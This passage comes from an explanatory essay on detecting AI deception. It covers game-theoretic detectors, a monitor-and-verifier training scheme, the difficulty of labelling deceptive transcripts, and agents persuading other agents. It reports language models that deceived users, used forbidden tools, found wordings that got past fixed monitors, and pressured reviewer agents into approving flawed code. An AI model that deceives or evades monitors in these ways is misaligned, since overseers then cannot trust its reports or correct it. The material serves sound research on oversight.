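- *Typical behaviour.* The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from that kind of sender and compresses each with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more. If the real offers compress unusually well or badly, the sender fails.
- *Expected reward.* The receiver simulates how much it would have earned from that kind of sender by now. If its real earnings are unusually high or low, the sender fails.

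Each check has a parameter, δ for the first and ω for the second, that determines what counts as unusual. A value of 0.1 accepts the middle 80% of simulated results, and 0.3 accepts only the middle 40%. The receiver permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either check. Once it has ruled out all of them, it concludes that it is facing an agent its model doesn't cover.

For example, suppose the sender offers 0.5 in the first round and 0.1 in each later round, and the receiver accepts every offer. After three rounds, the receiver has earned 0.7. A random sender would give it 0.7 or less in only 9% of cases, so if ω is 0.1, the receiver rules out a random sender in the third round.

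These checks need only a few hundred short simulations for each kind of sender, because the receiver doesn't search through the possible deceptions. The receiver learns only that none of its explanations fits, not what the sender is planning.

#### What the receiver does next

In the ultimatum game, the receiver responds by rejecting every further offer, so both players get nothing for the rest of the game. This works more as a threat than as a remedy. A level 1 sender can simulate the receiver, so it knows which offers would trigger the rejections and has a reason to avoid them. The threat wouldn't deter a sender too simple to predict it.

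In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the deceptive senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and be more generous to pass the checks. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

A fairer ratio doesn't always leave the receiver better off. Without the detector, the receiver earned about 0.1 a round against a deceptive sender. The best settings doubled this against the less selfish of the two deceivers, but some others cut it by more than half. Against the more selfish deceiver, the receiver gained only when both parameters were 0.1. At any other setting, the game soon broke down and both players lost.

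#### False alarms

The detector can also punish a sender who really is random. With ω at 0.3, the reward check alone rejects roughly 60% of random senders each round, because it accepts only the middle 40% of results. The receiver never reconsiders a rejection, so the probability of a false alarm grows with every round. In the simulations, it stayed below one half when both parameters were 0.1 and came close to 1 at the strictest settings.

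Even the detector's loosest settings reduced the receiver's earnings from random senders from 0.5 a round to about 0.4. That loss is as large as its biggest gain from the less selfish deceiver. If the receiver met only these two kinds of sender, the detector would raise its average earnings only if more than half of them were deceivers.

The receiver can simulate a known kind of sender to estimate how often it will accuse one by mistake, but it has no model of a deceiver to simulate, so it can't estimate how many deceivers it will miss.

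#### A deceiver who needs protection

The second game is zero-sum. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and the row player knows which. The column player has to guess from the row player's moves, since neither player sees any payoffs until all 12 rounds are over. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
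| Table 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose chance picks table 1. A simple row player plays Top, which reveals the table, so the column player chooses Middle and loses nothing. A level 1 row player plays Bottom instead. A level 0 column player then believes chance picked table 2, chooses Left and loses 4 points a round.

But a level 2 column player recognises the trick and chooses Right, so the row player loses 2 points a round. The row player can't model an opponent who understands the trick, so it attributes these moves to chance and keeps playing Bottom.

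With the detector, the row player notices that its opponent's moves don't fit its model. Only the check on typical behaviour works here, because the payoffs are hidden. The row player then switches to Top, the row with the better worst case, as an honest player would, and both players end up with 0. The detector has protected the row player, a would-be deceiver, from a more sophisticated one.

Neither check can catch a perfect imitator, such as the poacher who always behaves as type B would. An imitator who wants to earn more than the type it imitates must at some point behave differently from that type, but a patient one can stay within the limits of both checks. Unusual generosity can also set off the alarm, and so can erratic behaviour from an honest partner.

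### Paying a monitor for accusations that hold up

The receiver in the ultimatum game judges its partner only by the offers it gets. A company that runs an AI agent usually has a full record of what the agent did, but people may look only at the final result, so the agent can earn a high reward by cheating in steps they don't check. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a *monitor* that reads the whole record and a *verifier* that checks the monitor's reports.

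1. The agent does its task and earns a reward based on what the evaluator sees.
2. The monitor reads the full record and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that there is none.
3. The verifier scores this report. A correct accusation earns the monitor c points and a correct report of no deception earns 0. An invented accusation or a missed deception costs it c points.
4. The agent loses points in proportion to the score of an upheld accusation.

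Suppose a shopping agent completes 60% of its orders honestly, or all of them if it uses a forbidden tool. Each completed order is worth 1 point, and each upheld accusation costs the agent 1 point. If the monitor exposes a fraction q of forbidden uses, cheating earns 1 − q per order on average, so it stops paying once q exceeds 0.4. With a penalty of 2 points, q has to exceed only 0.2. But larger penalties also make false accusations more expensive for honest agents. If the verifier upholds an accusation against a fraction f of honest orders, the condition for a penalty of λ points becomes

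q − f > 0.4/λ.

#### The equilibrium

Li and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the monitor gives the highest-scoring report on every record the agent could produce, including those it never produces. The agent therefore can't rely on the monitor responding poorly to an unfamiliar trick. Such an equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many possible actions and reports.

With a perfect verifier, the monitor is truthful and the agent is honest in every such equilibrium if some honest policy achieves the highest true reward and if the expected penalty for deceiving exceeds what the agent gains by misleading the evaluator.

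A verifier that could apply the scoring rule perfectly would already be a perfect detector, because anyone could give it a report of "no deception" and see whether it deducted points. However, the argument doesn't need the penalty for missed deceptions. If every report of "no deception" scored 0, the monitor would still earn more by exposing a deception than by missing it, and would still lose points for inventing one. The verifier would then only have to check accusations, which come with evidence, much like a speaker's claim that comes with a proof.

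The result also allows for some mistakes. Let ε be the largest amount by which the verifier's average score for any report can differ from the correct score. With a perfect verifier, a truthful report always beats a false one by at least c points. Errors can lower the truthful report's score by ε and raise the false one's by ε, which leaves a gap of at least

c − 2ε.

If ε is less than c/2, the monitor still does best by being truthful. The penalties must also remain large enough to deter the agent.

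None of this shows how to find the equilibrium. In principle, one could work backwards from the best report on each possible record, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable when reports can contain any text. They use reinforcement learning instead and update the monitor faster than the agent. They prove that an idealised version of this training converges, but the proof doesn't cover training real language models.

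#### What happened in training

Li and colleagues tested the method on small language models from the Gemma and Qwen families in three settings. In the first, the model plays a professional who has a hidden goal or has made a mistake that no one else knows about, and a user questions it. In the second, it answers factual questions by searching, but can also use a forbidden tool that supplies the answers. In the third, it shops online and can also use two forbidden shortcuts.

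The starting models had already learned to deceive because they were rewarded only for results. The table gives percentages for the largest model, Qwen3-8B. "Honest success" means completing the task without a forbidden tool.

| Training | Deception in role-play | Forbidden tool use in search | Honest success in search | Honest success in shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for results only | 30.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
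| Fixed monitor that gives verdicts | 80.1 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 76.6 |
| Fixed monitor that gives evidence | 96.6 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 80.5 |
| Monitor that learns | 7.2 | 0.0 | 47.4 | 85.9 |
| Smaller monitor that learns | 5.6 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 85.2 |

The fixed monitors did worst in role-play. At first they caught simple lies, and deception became less common. But the agents kept trying new wordings, and when a wording got past the monitor, training reinforced it. For example, an agent that earned secret commissions on expensive brands learned to claim that it recommended them for their quality. Others admitted to something they had done deliberately but called it an accident.

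A monitor with only 3 billion parameters did about as well as one the same size as the agent, though it usually needed more training. This is encouraging for people who hope to supervise strong systems with weaker ones, but the agents were small too.

The role-play figures are less certain than the others because another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was used to label answers as deceptive. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples. An error rate of almost 7% makes it hard to tell a deception rate of 7.2% from zero.

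#### How much depends on the verifier

Each accusation has to name the suspicious behaviour, quote evidence from the record, and explain how the two are connected, so that the verifier's job is easier. A simple program checks that the quotations appear in the record. A language model then reasons step by step about whether they support the accusation.

In the search setting, the complete verifier rejected 9% of valid accusations and approved 2% of false ones. When Li and colleagues removed the check on quotations, the verifier approved 51% of false accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time. The result was just as bad when they removed the step-by-step reasoning, because the verifier then rejected 87% of valid accusations.

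Li and colleagues report that the complete verifier meets the theorem's condition, with an error of 0.176c. But this number is twice the larger of the verifier's two error rates, so it appears to measure average error, while the theorem limits worst-case error. Suppose a verifier always rejects valid accusations about one kind of deception, which makes up 1% of cases. Training gives an agent a strong incentive to find that kind of deception. The verifier's average error is only 0.02c, but its worst-case error is 2c, four times the limit.

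The search and shopping tasks also suit this method because using a forbidden tool leaves a trace in the record, so the verifier doesn't have to decide what the agent believed or intended.

### Why it is hard to find examples of deception

Designers who do want to detect intent need a way to test their detectors. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the necessary examples don't yet exist. They focus on *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To measure how well a detector finds it, designers need transcripts that definitely contain strategic deception and others that definitely don't.

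Wrong labels can make a good detector look worse than a bad one. Suppose a test has 100 transcripts labelled "deceptive", but in 40 of them the model was only acting out a story. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag the other 60 and appear to miss 40% of cases. A detector that responded to any false statement might flag all 100 and get a perfect score.

#### Reflex or plan?

A stick insect misleads predators but doesn't plan to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea what its owner believes. One could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical.

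The same doubt arises with a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't penalise. It may have been hiding its reasons, or just have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, but the summaries alone aren't enough to tell.

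#### Lying or acting?

Language models usually try to be honest, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage lying. One prompt from MASK, a widely used test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro said everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. MASK counts this answer as dishonest, although the model may have thought it was writing fiction.

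Smith and colleagues asked several models whether prompts like this were likely to come up in real use. Most rated them much less plausible than a comparison set of real prompts. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have led the models to treat the prompts as unrealistic, so the results don't prove that a model recognizes the fiction while it is answering.

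In an early version of another test, a user asks a biology question, says that the correct answer would help to build a weapon, and requests a single letter as the answer. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter looks like a deliberate attempt to mislead the user, but a serious deceiver would be unlikely to reveal that aim.

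#### Lying or mistaken?

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, expecting it to lie about its identity. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen under most kinds of questioning, whereas with the MASK prompts it almost always returned to its own identity when told to stop role-playing. It also rated the Qwen prompt as far more plausible than those in MASK. Smith and colleagues concluded that Gemini might have accepted the claim, in which case its answers were honest.

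All these cases are difficult because the same behaviour can fit several combinations of beliefs and goals. Biologists can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they know it wants food or safety. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. When a model only converses, it also takes no actions that might contradict its words.

#### Possible ways around the problem

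Smith and colleagues consider five alternatives, all of which they think are useful but insufficient:

- *Detecting known falsehoods instead of intent.* Examples are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish that the model believes its statement is false.
- *Reading the model's written reasoning.* A stated plan to deceive is good evidence. But if researchers label every other transcript "honest", they can't tell whether a detector recognises deception or only talk about deception.
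- *Training a belief into a model.* This sometimes works, but researchers have to check that it did. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, checking becomes harder.
- *Studying deception that arises naturally.* An agent's actions can reveal what it believes, but a realistic setting also allows more innocent explanations.
- *Testing on simple cases and hoping for the best.* A detector that works on reflexes may also work on plans, but nobody can confirm this without examples of plans.

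They recommend changing what the model knows about its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes. This is close to the behavioural test in Ward and colleagues' definition. Each example needs its own careful experiment, so building a large set of reliable labels takes a lot of work.

A designer can avoid much of the problem by choosing to detect a behaviour that leaves a record, as Li and colleagues did with the use of forbidden tools. Smith and colleagues agree that a detector for a clearly specified behaviour would be useful, although we might learn little from it about strategic deception.

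### Influence that a fact-checker would miss

Checking statements against documents is another way to avoid questions about intent. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, give some idea of what this would catch. In three of their settings, one AI agent asks another to approve something the second should reject, such as a program with a known security flaw. They told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared how often it got approval with how often agents without that instruction did.

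| Instruction | Increase in approvals (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 |
| Persuade | 18.9 |
| Coerce | 5.7 |

Part of each increase may come from repeated attempts, since the instructed agents could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

The researchers distinguish false assertions about the world from an agent's lies about its own abilities or access. A fact-checker that looked only for the first kind would miss an agent that falsely claimed to have no access to a file. For both kinds, the graders counted a claim as false only if the documents contradicted it, so a lie about something the documents didn't cover could also go undetected.

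The persuasion figure suggests a further limit. The researchers told those agents not to make false claims, but arguments and framing alone seem to have changed many decisions. An overseer with a perfect fact-checker could therefore still approve things it should reject.

These experiments don't solve the labelling problem either. The deceptive agents were told to deceive, so their transcripts may not resemble those of an agent that deceives for its own reasons.

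### Is it enough to inspect the agent?

Whether an action deceives also depends on the agent's surroundings. A false report misleads only readers who believe it, and even a true report can mislead someone who lacks the context. A system might even deceive people through its interaction with the world although no single part of it looks deceptive. Some people conclude that a complete test for deception would have to predict an action's consequences in the whole environment, which may be intractable, so they prefer to examine properties of the agent alone, such as the goals it pursues.

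In the smoke alarm example, an observer could quickly compute the true answer from three sensors. But if an agent says that a recipe for a new protein is safe, finding the true answer may take months of laboratory work, which makes even a single report difficult to check. This argument is informal. It doesn't define a class of environments or prove a lower bound, so it isn't a hardness theorem like the others.

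One objection is that the argument concerns successful deception, whereas a designer mostly wants to know whether the agent will try to deceive. An agent is likely to try if deception would serve one of its goals and nothing prevents it from finding and carrying out the plan. Researchers can look for this tendency in simple test environments, even if they can't recognise every deceptive act in a complicated one.

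The reply is that the environment also affects how likely an agent is to try to deceive, so a simple test may mislead. It may also train agents to behave well only while being tested. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment and deleting those that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and reproduce slowly during it. When he made the test harder to recognise, they began to speed up at random, so some passed by luck.

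Simulated organisms are weak evidence about AI systems, but Li and colleagues' fixed monitors had a similar effect on language models. Using a detector to decide which behaviour to reward also selects for whatever the detector misses.
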